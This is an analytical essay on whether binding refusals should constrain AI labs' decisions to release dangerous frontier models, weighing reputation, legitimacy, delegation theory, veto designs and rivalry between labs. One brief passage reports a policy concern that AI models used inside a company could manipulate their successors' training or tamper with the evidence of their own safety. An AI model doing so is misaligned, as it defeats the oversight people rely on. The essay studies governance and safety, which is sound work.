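The threshold depends heavily on whether people notice a broken promise and how they respond. In Barro and Gordon's basic model, the public withdraws its trust for only one period. The lab would then lose just 3.4*w*, and *w* would have to be at least 0.88. If people never forgave a broken promise but noticed only half of them, the threshold would be 0.64.

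There is some evidence that people often wouldn't notice if a company weakened its commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the labs' safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the material changes, the company didn't disclose the direction of the change in its own account of the revision. The figure was 70 per cent for weakened commitments and 52 per cent for strengthened ones. On a more lenient standard, which counts any mention of the general subject as disclosure, 30 per cent of changes went unannounced.

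An AI model did the first round of this coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A lab can also choose to fix the problem. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every recent revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can find each edit.

Outsiders know even less about what companies do in practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made in 2023, using only what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights, 11 companies scored zero. Those companies may have good security, but the public can't reward companies for keeping a promise if it can't tell whether they have kept it.

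Reputation also restrains a lab only through people who can stop dealing with it, such as customers who can cancel their subscriptions and researchers who can resign. Someone who might die in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help has no such power over the lab.

### When one release could be decisive

The reputation argument assumes that a lab will always need to be trusted again. That would not hold if a release put the lab so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's trust, or did so much damage that ordinary business never resumed. In either case, the threat of losing trust would not restrain the lab's leaders, however much they valued the future.

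Even a release that fell short of this could be too tempting. For a lab with a *w* of 0.9, future trust is worth 3.4 × 9 = 30.6. That justifies giving up 3 to refuse a release, but not 40. The lab could keep its word through a dozen smaller refusals and then break it over the model for which people most needed the promise. A good record in small matters is weak evidence about a very large one, which limits Schelling's advice to build trust through a series of small bargains. Barro and Gordon found that reputation restrains policymakers least in emergencies such as wars, when they care most about the present. The final stage of a race to build far more capable AI could feel like an emergency to the people in it.

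If everyone knows which period will be the last, trust can fail from the beginning. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a game theory text, illustrates this with a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another. The store has no reason to start a price war in the last town, since it has no later competitors to scare off. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the second-to-last town wouldn't scare anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

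Labs don't know which release will be decisive, or whether any will be, so some trust in them can survive. Someone who expects AI to remain a business with several close rivals and a new model every few months can reasonably think that reputation will do much to restrain labs. The case for binding refusals is much stronger for someone who thinks a single model could be decisive.

Because a release could be decisive, a binding refusal would need to take effect beforehand. A fine or a lawsuit afterwards would come too late, just as a loss of trust would. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand.

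The person with the veto must also be hard to win over. Schelling imagines a house buyer who wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is his final offer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. This makes his offer credible unless the seller finds the third person and offers a small sum to cancel the bet. A lab's promise to obey its board has the same weakness if the chief executive can persuade the directors to change their minds when the decision comes.

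### Legitimacy

The two arguments so far would not apply to a lab that always made the right decision and that everyone trusted to do so. Some people would still object to leaving the decision to its leaders. They hold that a release can expose people to a severe risk they never agreed to, and that those people should have some control over the decision, either directly or through institutions that answer to them. The people at risk have no such control when a lab's leaders decide alone, so on this view the arrangement is wrong even if the decisions are good.

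Jackson's article on GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to this view. Jackson credits OpenAI for dropping the model but calls it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one to decide. Many of Jackson's reasons are practical, such as the financial pressure to release, OpenAI's earlier security failures, and the temptation for trailing labs to ignore safety concerns. These are reasons to expect worse decisions in future, and a lab could answer them with a long enough record of good decisions, but that record still wouldn't give the public a say.

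Political philosophers use "domination" to mean being at the mercy of someone else's choices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Philip Pettit's definition, on which people are free from domination only if nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. The test is whether they can challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. A tenant whose landlord can evict them at any moment fails this test, even if the landlord is kind and never does it. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies and argues that a company's power can make people less free even if the company never uses it.

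Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria. The labs' voluntary commitments did worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and the ability to withstand shocks. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices strong on accountability and adequate on legitimacy and non-domination. Rost acknowledges that these are one person's ratings, and a voluntary scheme was likely to do badly on a test of whether outsiders can override a company.

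The medical comparison is still useful because patients don't run the companies that make their devices either. A regulator can keep a device off the market or recall it, and patients can ask for a different treatment.

One objection to binding refusals is that every company makes decisions that affect outsiders. A factory closure can ruin a town, and a carmaker that builds heavier cars makes the roads more dangerous for pedestrians, but people don't generally think the town or the pedestrians should have a veto. A reader who commented on Jackson's article thought that OpenAI alone could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. A binding refusal is compatible with that view, since it never forces a lab to release anything. But the same reasoning could support a company's freedom to sell what it makes, which a binding refusal does limit.

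Unlike most companies, AI labs could, in the worst case, kill thousands of people. Those people couldn't protect themselves by not using the product, and no compensation could undo their deaths. Labs also have most of the evidence about the danger, so outsiders often can't judge the risk for themselves. Drug companies and airlines can endanger many people too, but a regulator can usually refuse them permission. Leaders of AI labs have much more freedom than people in charge of similar dangers normally do.

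This argument applies only to severe risks. The release of a slightly better coding assistant is not the public's business, so the argument supports a veto with narrow triggers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose such a veto for a different problem, the military use of AI research. A committee could block only transfers or deployments that met thresholds set in advance, such as a violation of international law. The proposal includes a right of appeal and protection from retaliation for people who object. They point to the ethics boards that must approve medical research on human subjects before it begins.

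One argument for the proposal uses a small mathematical model in which responsibility fades as more people share a decision. With six people in the chain, only about 13 per cent of the responsibility remains enforceable, compared with 100 per cent with a veto. But the 100 per cent is an assumption of the model, so the model illustrates the argument and is not evidence for it.

Sahoo and colleagues also want members of the affected communities to have as much decision-making power on such a committee as the technical experts. If the legitimacy argument is right, this is essential. A safety officer with no financial stake and complete job security could resolve the conflict of interest and make the lab's promise credible. But if nobody outside the company could question that officer, the public would still depend on someone's goodwill.

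How much this matters depends on whether people value control over the risks they face for its own sake or only because it leads to better decisions. Someone who cares only about results would prefer a wise chief executive to a clumsy committee, and a binding rule can produce mistakes of its own. A national veto would only partly satisfy people who value control itself, because the danger from a frontier model crosses borders. An American regulator with a veto would answer to American voters, and people elsewhere would still have no say.

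## The case for discretion, and rules that can be overridden

A binding rule meant to keep dangerous models off the market can also block a safe one if the rule is wrong. People who would leave the decision to a lab's leadership have to believe that rules for frontier models will often be wrong, and that leaders who are free to depart from them will correct more mistakes than they make. They can believe this without thinking that chief executives are unusually wise or selfless.

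### Rules written too early

Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion at the AI Action Summit, cites the American standard that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Participants stressed how hard it would be to set a similar number for frontier AI. Aviation engineers can draw on decades of flights, but a new AI model has no such history, and the next one may differ in important ways.

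Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes this uncertainty to the technology's rapid development and the still-limited understanding of its risks. The Forum is the labs' industry body and has an interest in flexible rules, but Schuett and colleagues, who work at research institutes and the OECD, saw the same problem.

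Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that rigid commitments make bad decisions harder later if the people who write them foresee the future well. If they don't, he says, the commitments get in the way of good decisions, and staff spend months meeting a requirement when other safety work would reduce risk more.

But immature tests make leaders' judgment worse too. If nobody can measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, the chief executive doesn't know either, and has a financial interest in concluding that it wouldn't. Doubt about thresholds is mainly a reason not to fix a number for years. A rule could instead specify who must agree to a release and let those people update the threshold. If the threshold is too lax to catch a new danger, leaders can still hold the model back.

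### What leaders know and what they want

Leaders may also know things that a rule's writers did not foresee. A model may have crossed a threshold only because the test questions leaked into its training data. Staff may have built a safeguard that didn't exist when the board approved the rule. Attackers may be exploiting a software flaw that the withheld model could help defenders fix.

Economists treat this as a problem of delegation, in which someone in authority must decide how much freedom to give a person who knows more but wants something different. In the usual model, the harm from a decision grows with the square of its distance from the right one, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) applies this model to managers who know which investments are worthwhile but always want to spend too much.

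Suppose a company's leaders decide how many weeks of extra safety work each model needs before release. They know the right number for each model but, under commercial pressure, always choose two weeks fewer. Their bias *b* is 2, so discretion produces a squared error of 2² = 4 on every model.

The alternative is a fixed rule that sets the same delay for every model. If the right delay is *x*, the best fixed delay is the average of *x*. The loss for each model is then (*x* − average)², and the expected loss is the variance of *x*, which reflects what could not be foreseen when the rule was written. The loss under discretion is *b*², so the fixed rule is better when *b*² is larger than that variance.

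If the variance is 1, the right delay typically differs from the average by about a week. The rule produces a loss of 1 and discretion a loss of 4, so the rule is better. If the variance is 9, the typical difference is three weeks. The rule then produces a loss of 9, and discretion is better even though the leaders are as biased as before. A conflict of interest therefore justifies a rule only if it is large compared with the variation among the situations the rule would treat alike.

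A rule written too early may also rest on a wrong estimate of the average delay needed. An error of two weeks would add 2² = 4 to the rule's expected loss. In the case with a variance of 1, that loss would rise to 5, making discretion the better choice. But leaders make errors too, and the variance of those errors adds to the loss from discretion in the same way. Better tests can reduce the rule's loss. If the rule ties the delay to test results that explain two-thirds of the variation, a variance of 9 falls to 3, which is less than the loss of 2² = 4 from leaders with a bias of 2.

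A lab can combine a fixed rule with discretion by setting a minimum delay and letting leaders choose a longer one. Suppose the right delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 16 weeks, and leaders want three weeks less than the right delay. The average squared error, measured in weeks, is 9 under complete discretion and 12 under a fixed delay of ten weeks, but only 6 under a seven-week minimum. For models that need more than ten weeks, leaders already choose more than seven, so the squared error is still 9. For the rest, leaders want less than seven weeks, so the minimum applies and the average squared error is 3.

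*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates the classical result behind this example. When situations are spread evenly, as they are here, a single limit is the best rule as long as the bias is less than half the range (six weeks in this example). With a larger bias, the best rule ignores the better-informed person. Alonso and Matouschek found that complete discretion is never optimal in their model, because a limit on the most extreme choices always improves on it.

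Limits of this kind still leave most decisions with leadership, and some research counts against giving anyone a veto. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that someone in charge should hand control to a better-informed person if their interests don't conflict too much relative to the uncertainty the person in charge faces. Keeping a veto usually left the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict was extreme. People who know they could be vetoed have a reason to slant what they propose and report.

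The conflict of interest over a frontier model may well be extreme, since a lab can profit from a release even when the harm to society far exceeds that profit. The squared loss also fits catastrophes badly, because it gives the same penalty to a release two weeks too early as to one two weeks too late. Few people would accept that if the early release could start an epidemic.

### When overriding a false alarm pays

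Many release decisions are yes-or-no choices. This matters because, when only a few situations are possible, more uncertainty doesn't always favour more discretion, and neither does a slightly smaller bias (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009, *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*). For yes-or-no decisions, it is easier to count the mistakes directly.

Suppose a lab proposes 100 releases over several years, and 10 of the models are dangerous. Its tests flag 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones. A strict rule would block all 17, so more than half of the refusals would be false alarms. Now suppose leaders review the 17 and override 7 of the refusals, releasing 6 safe models and 1 dangerous one.

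The leaders are right six times out of seven, which is much better than chance. But suppose a dangerous release costs 20 times as much as a blocked safe one. The overrides then save 6 units and lose 20, for a net loss of 14:

| | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 9 | 2 | 9 + 40 = 49 |
| Rule with leaders' overrides | 3 | 3 | 3 + 60 = 63 |

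The overrides would have been a net benefit if leaders had recognised the one true alarm, or if releasing a dangerous model did less than six times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If it does 20 times as much harm, leaders have to be right in more than 20 out of every 21 overrides, or about 95 per cent. Even if they had recognised and released all nine safe models, the one dangerous release would have left them 11 units behind.

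Cruder tests could reverse the result, because they would produce more false alarms, which leaves more to gain from letting someone correct them. If the tests flagged 40 safe models and leaders correctly released 25 of them, the leaders could make one mistake and still have a net gain of 5.

Much depends on the ratio of 20. For a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice, the ratio might be 2 or 3, and leaders should be free to use their judgment. For a model that could help start an epidemic, it might be in the thousands. The ratio falls if the blocked model would have done a lot of good, or if the delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

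The tests in this example also miss two dangerous models. If leaders caught one of them using their own judgment but mistakenly held back three safe models, the net gain would be 17 units. A binding rule still lets leaders withhold models that pass the tests, so a lab can use their extra knowledge whenever it gives a reason for caution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, complained that the first version of OpenAI's policy had no veto points and treated the decisions to proceed and to halt symmetrically. Halting should be easier than proceeding when releasing a dangerous model does so much more harm than withholding a safe one.

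### Gaming the checklist

People adapt to a fixed checklist. Karnofsky argues that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they try to meet its wording rather than its purpose. If a rule requires attackers to fail on 95 per cent of a fixed set of prompts, a team can train the model on those prompts and leave it just as vulnerable to others.

A rule with severe consequences also puts pressure on the people who apply it. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, everyone there has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions. GovAI lists this perverse incentive among Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Leaders may describe a model's dangers more honestly if admitting them doesn't force the company to stop.

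But honesty about a danger doesn't protect anyone if the company releases the model anyway. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for its candour but points out that outsiders now have "only statements of intent" and must choose whether to trust the leaders to decide well.

Discretion also leaves the underlying motive in place. A chief executive who wants to release a model has the same reason to see it as safe with or without a checklist, but without one there is no agreed score to check that conclusion against. The pressure would ease if someone who loses nothing when the model is withheld judged whether it had crossed the threshold.

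Karnofsky's experience comes from a company that judged its own models under a rule it could rewrite. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that what really mattered was always whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. If so, his experience is good evidence against strict rules that a lab applies to itself. It is weaker evidence about strict rules that someone else applies, although staff who dislike the likely result could still test a model half-heartedly.

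### Who would hold the veto

Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, suggested that OpenAI let either of two people, the chair of its Safety Advisory Group or the head of its preparedness team, veto development and deployment. If either thought a model had an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, that seemed to Akash a good enough reason to stop.

A reader replied that the veto would change who got the job. A company will fill the post of safety chief more carefully if it carries a veto, perhaps with someone who is less likely to use it. The choice may then be between a compliant official with a veto and a more independent one who can only advise, rather than between the same person with and without a veto. The reader would rather have someone who spots problems and has to persuade people than someone who "can veto but spots no problems".

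If ten models were dangerous, an independent adviser who noticed eight of them and persuaded leadership to stop seven times out of ten would prevent 5.6 dangerous releases on average. An official with a veto who noticed only five would prevent all five of those releases. The adviser prevents more releases than the official as long as leadership listens more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

That last condition is the weak point in the argument. Leaders will probably listen least when they most want to release the model, so an adviser who does well on average may fail in the cases that matter most. A post without the power to block a release may also put off good candidates, who have little reason to take responsibility for risks they can't stop. But the reader was right that giving the post a veto isn't enough if the chief executive chooses who fills it.

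A lab could have the board appoint the veto holder, or it could separate the job of finding problems from the power to veto. An independent team of investigators would look for problems and report them directly to a committee that held the veto. The investigators would be a less obvious target for a chief executive who wanted a quiet safety team, because they wouldn't hold the veto themselves. The committee wouldn't need to be expert at finding flaws, but it would depend on the investigators, so leadership could still weaken the veto by cutting their budget or their access to models.

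### Who answers for the decision

When one person decides, everyone knows whom to blame. If a safety officer, a chief executive and a board all have to agree, each can assume that the others will catch a mistake, and each can blame the others after a disaster. Mowshowitz notes that, in theory, if one body can overrule another's decision, it is really the one making the decision. In practice, the directors may hear about a release late, or may not feel able to use their power.

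The need for clear responsibility is a good argument against vague shared authority, but a weaker one against a veto. Knowing that the chief executive is responsible does little good if nobody can overrule them. A lab can also divide the decision so that each person answers for a different part. The safety officer could certify that the test results support the finding, and the chief executive could certify that the release is worth its risks. The board could then record whether it accepts the remaining risk and how each director voted.

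### Overrides that cost something

A lab can make a rule less rigid without giving leadership the last word, by allowing overrides but making them difficult. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how world trade rules do this. Governments may set tariffs as they like below a negotiated cap, but they must show that circumstances justify exceeding it.

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, found that a limit with an escape clause of this kind is the best arrangement when the facts are easy enough to check. The better-informed person acts freely up to the limit, and beyond it can ask for a check and then do whatever the facts support. When checking is harder, they add, it may be better to require it only for intermediate choices. For an AI lab, how hard it is to check depends on what leaders claim. An auditor could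 probably establish within days whether test questions had leaked into the training data, but establishing that a model would never deceive its users would take far longer.

Checking the facts is better than just making an override unpleasant. If overriding a rule only takes time or causes embarrassment, leaders will still do it for the releases that are worth the most to the company, whether or not those are the safe ones.

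**Approval by a second body.** Under this design, leadership can propose an override but can't carry it out alone, so the refusal remains binding. This answers the objections about thresholds set early and unforeseen information, because leaders can put new facts before the reviewers. In the example with 100 releases, if reviewers approved all six sound overrides, they would have to stop the bad one more than 70 per cent of the time for the overrides to do more good than harm. GovAI similarly suggests requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability, and thinks this would be a relatively small burden on the company.

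Leaders can make this review a formality by choosing the reviewers, writing the only briefing they see, or asking for an answer by the next morning. Reviewers therefore need their own access to the test results and to the staff who disagreed. Leaders would find it harder to control an outside supervisor in these ways.

**A supermajority.** Suppose seven directors vote on each override in the same example. Each independently has an 80 per cent chance of approving a sound override and a 40 per cent chance of approving the bad one. If four votes are enough, the board approves 97 per cent of sound overrides and 29 per cent of bad ones, and the expected gains and losses are both 5.8 units, so they cancel out. If five votes are needed, the approval rates fall to 85 and 10 per cent, and the expected result is a net gain of about 3 units instead of a loss of 14.

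The improvement comes from the directors' independence. If they all rely on the chief executive's presentation and vote the same way, they approve the bad override 40 per cent of the time however many votes the rule requires, and the expected result is a loss of 3.2 units. A supermajority therefore corrects more of the leaders' bias when directors look into the question themselves. A chief executive who influences appointments can also fill the board with supporters until the larger majority is easy to reach.

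Requiring leaders to publish signed reasons for their decisions leaves them free to act on new information and makes it clearer who is responsible. Karnofsky saw a mild version of this at Anthropic. When staff considered loosening a safeguard, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report, and he thinks this discouraged changes that added risk.

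The evaluation organisation METR originally proposed a much harsher rule for labs that went ahead with dangerous work because their rivals were doing so. These labs would have to tell their employees, their board and the authorities outright that they were using an exception and that their work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, now thinks tests can show less than the proposal assumed. Labs are often in a "grey zone" where they can't make a good case that the risk is low, but can't show convincingly that it is high either. Leaders can then publish an accurate explanation that commits them to almost nothing.

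Companies can redact the important parts of their explanations or publish them after the release. GovAI doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk but still defending a release would cause the same reaction as breaking a promise to pause. Explanations work best when someone who reads them can still stop the release.

A **waiting period** of, say, 30 days before an override takes effect gives people time to object. It also lets leaders who were reacting to a rival's launch reconsider. This corrects for momentary pressure but not for a lasting bias. The delay is also too long when new information is urgent, such as a software flaw that attackers are already using. A lab would need an emergency exception, and leaders would be tempted to call other situations emergencies. They could also start the waiting period before testing was complete, leaving little time to object once the results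 were known.

Waiting periods and published reasons don't make a refusal binding, so they are more useful alongside a second body's approval than in place of it.

Refusals that expire are the most direct reply to the worry about outdated thresholds. If a refusal lapses after 90 days unless a safety committee renews it, a mistaken ban can't stay in place through neglect, and the committee has to reconsider it as tests and safeguards improve. But leadership can simply wait for the refusal to lapse, and can make renewal less likely by scheduling the meeting late or understaffing the committee.

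A lab could withhold every model by default until the responsible body approves its release. Each release would require recorded approval, so nobody could avoid responsibility by staying silent. Anthropic already has this default for risk reports that depend heavily on the risks from rivals' models.

Delegation theory gives this design some support. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the rule that does best in the worst case when nobody knows how likely different situations are. The best rule has a default that is always available, forbids small departures from it, and allows a range of larger ones. In safety work, this would mean that leaders could not trim a week from the standard delay, but could shorten it substantially when the case was strong. This would prevent the small, convenient departures that a biased person would choose with the weakest reasons.

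The result is hard to apply to a lab because the rule also varies the limits at random. With fixed limits, no rule does better in the worst case than either complete discretion or none. A lab would have a hard time explaining to its staff why it chose safety requirements at random.

A default of no release does not correct false alarms and may prolong them, because a refusal stands until someone acts. Leadership can also get around the default by calling a release something else, such as a research preview or an extended test with customers, or by getting one standing approval for a whole family of models. To prevent this, the rule has to define release broadly and require a new approval whenever a model becomes substantially more capable.

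If the committee misses its deadline, an expiry rule would end the refusal, while a default of no release would keep it in place. A lab can combine the two by requiring the committee to vote again on day 90 and keeping the model unreleased until it does. If the committee never meets, leadership should be able to take the case to another body that can approve the release, but should not be able to approve it alone.

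## Whether one lab should bind itself when its rivals do not

Leaders may want to override a refusal even when they agree that a model is dangerous, because a rival is about to release one that is just as dangerous. On this view, a rule that forces one lab to stop badly hurts that lab without making anyone safer. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

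### The collective-action argument

Anthropic calls this a collective-action problem, meaning that everyone would do better if they all held back, but holding back alone doesn't pay. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. If a careful lab stops, its rivals continue.
2. At least one rival is less careful and could soon build similar models, so the least careful labs set the pace.
3. The careful lab loses money, staff and influence, and with them the means to do safety research on the most capable models.
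4. These losses add more risk than the lab removes by stopping.

Suppose the careful lab's model carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's model carries a 3 per cent risk. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 4 per cent. If the careful lab refuses to proceed, its own risk falls to zero, but the rival's may rise as it picks up customers and staff. The refusal reduces the total risk if the rival's risk rises to 3.5 per cent, but increases it if the rival's risk rises to 4.5 per cent.

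When one lab withholds a model alone, it lowers total risk only if the risk it removes exceeds the risk it causes rivals to add. A very careful lab removes less risk by doing so. If its own risk were only 0.2 per cent, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in a rival's risk would cancel the benefit.

This makes the argument tempting for any lab whose leaders think they are the careful ones. Three labs might each carry a 1 per cent risk, and each might believe that if it alone stopped, the other two would add 1.5 points between them, raising the total from 3 to 3.5 per cent. Each may be right. But if all three continue for this reason, the total stays at 3 per cent, although it would be zero if they all stopped.

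The calculation also changes if rivals might follow. In the first example, suppose the rival's risk falls to 2 per cent if it follows the careful lab's lead and rises to 4.5 per cent if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that it follows, the expected total is 4.5 − 2.5*p*, which is below 4 whenever *p* is more than 20 per cent. The careful lab can therefore have good reason to stop even if it thinks its rival will probably carry on.

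### What the evidence shows about rivals

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. Labs do copy each other, however. After Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. OpenAI had earlier adopted reports on capabilities and safeguards that parallel Anthropic's, and had drawn on Meta's framework in choosing which dangers to track. These steps are much smaller sacrifices than giving up a model, so they are weak evidence that a rival would copy a pause.

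Rosenbacke and colleagues also examined fifty older safeguards, including football referees and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. Almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for others. But a list of safeguards that caught on probably leaves out rules that nobody copied, so it shows that unilateral steps can spread but not how often they do.

How much a pause sets a lab back relative to its rivals depends on how close they are. A lab with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be ahead, but a lab with a three-week lead could not. Outsiders usually can't tell how large a lab's lead is, because they don't see its rivals' unreleased models.

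The length of a pause probably determines whether a lab loses its means to do safety research. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It remained a leading lab. A year-long pause would be much harder to withstand, partly because labs have committed to spend so much that they can't go long without new revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

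The argument that a careful lab that stops will fall behind and leave the world more dangerous is a forecast, and the people making it have a financial interest in believing it. Nobody has yet observed the whole sequence. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation "has not yet arisen", though the company thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### Refusing a release and halting training

The argument against a lab binding itself alone is weaker when the lab commits to withholding a finished model than when it commits to halting training. Withholding a model loses the lab sales, but its researchers can still study the model and use it to test safeguards. It also prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers. A lab that halts training has no new model to study and falls further behind each month.

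To see the difference, divide the careful lab's 1 per cent risk into 0.6 from misuse by customers and 0.4 from theft and internal use. The other figures below are also illustrative:

| Decision | Lab's own risk (%) | Rival's risk (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Refuse release, same internal use | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Refuse release, much more internal use | 0.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
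| Halt training | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Refusing to release a model removes less of the lab's own risk than halting training does, but it gives the better result in this example because the rival gains less.

Heavy internal use can cancel the benefit of withholding a model. Anthropic's policy describes the risk that models used widely inside an AI company could manipulate how their successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about their own safety. A lab that withholds a model from customers but sets thousands of copies to work on its next model has mostly moved the risk inside the company. It has also kept pace with its rivals, so it can hardly claim that refusing to release the model would make it lose its place at the frontier.

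If the lab also restricts internal use, refusing to release a model protects people better but slows the lab more, and it begins to resemble a halt in training. A binding rule on release therefore needs to include a limit on internal use, though not necessarily a ban. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in hacking ability.

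Rivals also find it harder to see what happens inside a lab. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis. A rival that suspects a lab of racing in private has little reason to slow down.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

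A lab can also promise to be careful if its rivals are careful too. Anthropic sets out three such commitments in an appendix to its policy. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has been careless.

| Situation | What the lab has to establish | What the lab then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
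| Anthropic's competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, and delays until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
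| A rival of OpenAI is careless | Rigorous confirmation that the rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, under three conditions |

Anthropic's two promises to delay cover less than they seem to. "Highly capable" refers to the company's threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither promise. Neither would require a delay in a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. The collective-action argument is about this case, and Anthropic has chosen to keep its discretion there. It does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

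Another weakness is that Anthropic would struggle to verify when its promises apply. It would need to know what its competitors are building in secret to tell whether it is in the lead, and to see their security and internal monitoring to tell whether they are careful. The company admits that it often won't have enough information. Because the promises apply only when the evidence is clear or strong, the company is free to proceed when it is unsure.

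OpenAI's trigger is easier to check when a rival has released its model, because outsiders can test whether the model helps with dangerous requests. The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders can't test.

OpenAI may use the clause only if lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

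These conditions make labs slower to lower their standards in response to one another, but may not stop them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of attacks and a careless rival's block 60 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, and any other lab with the same clause could follow. Only the condition on overall risk limits this, and each lab would apply it only to its own decision. If five labs each added 0.2 percentage points of risk and considered that too little to matter, together they would add a full point.

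Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgment, so outsiders might not learn that a rival's carelessness had changed the decision.

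Anthropic's three commitments can only raise its standards, but a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise to match the careful ones. If Anthropic then partly justifies going ahead by pointing to rivals' risks when the industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must address how it compares with competitors, how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

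Competition can therefore justify an exception to a binding refusal without letting company leaders grant it. The refusal could stay in force until a board or an outside body had confirmed what the rival did. The rule could also set minimum safeguards that apply whatever rivals do, which would stop the drop from 95 to 61.

### Rules that take effect once enough labs have signed

A lab could also sign a rule that takes effect only once the lab's rivals have signed too. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 4 if both stop and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2 each.

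Now suppose each lab can sign a rule that forces both to stop, but only if both have signed. If the other lab has signed, a lab gets 4 by signing and 2 by not signing. If the other lab hasn't signed, the rule doesn't take effect, and both get 2 either way. Signing can't leave a lab worse off, because no lab has to stop alone.

That result depends on the rule being binding. If either lab could quietly ignore it after signing, it would again be tempted by the payoff of 5, and the other lab would expect this. A conditional rule removes the fear of stopping alone, but someone must still be able to detect a breach and respond to it.

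With more labs, someone has to decide how many must sign before the rule takes effect. If all five leading labs must sign, any one of them can block the rule. If four are enough, each lab would like to stay out and race ahead while the other four hold back. The Paris climate agreement took effect once at least 55 countries producing at least 55 per cent of emissions had joined. For AI, counting the labs close to the frontier would make more sense than counting signatures, because one close rival matters more than ten distant followers.

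Some of those rivals may be in other countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues report Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union, which hardly trusted each other, let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can judge a training run, and a voluntary rule can't bind a lab that never signs it, whereas a law could.

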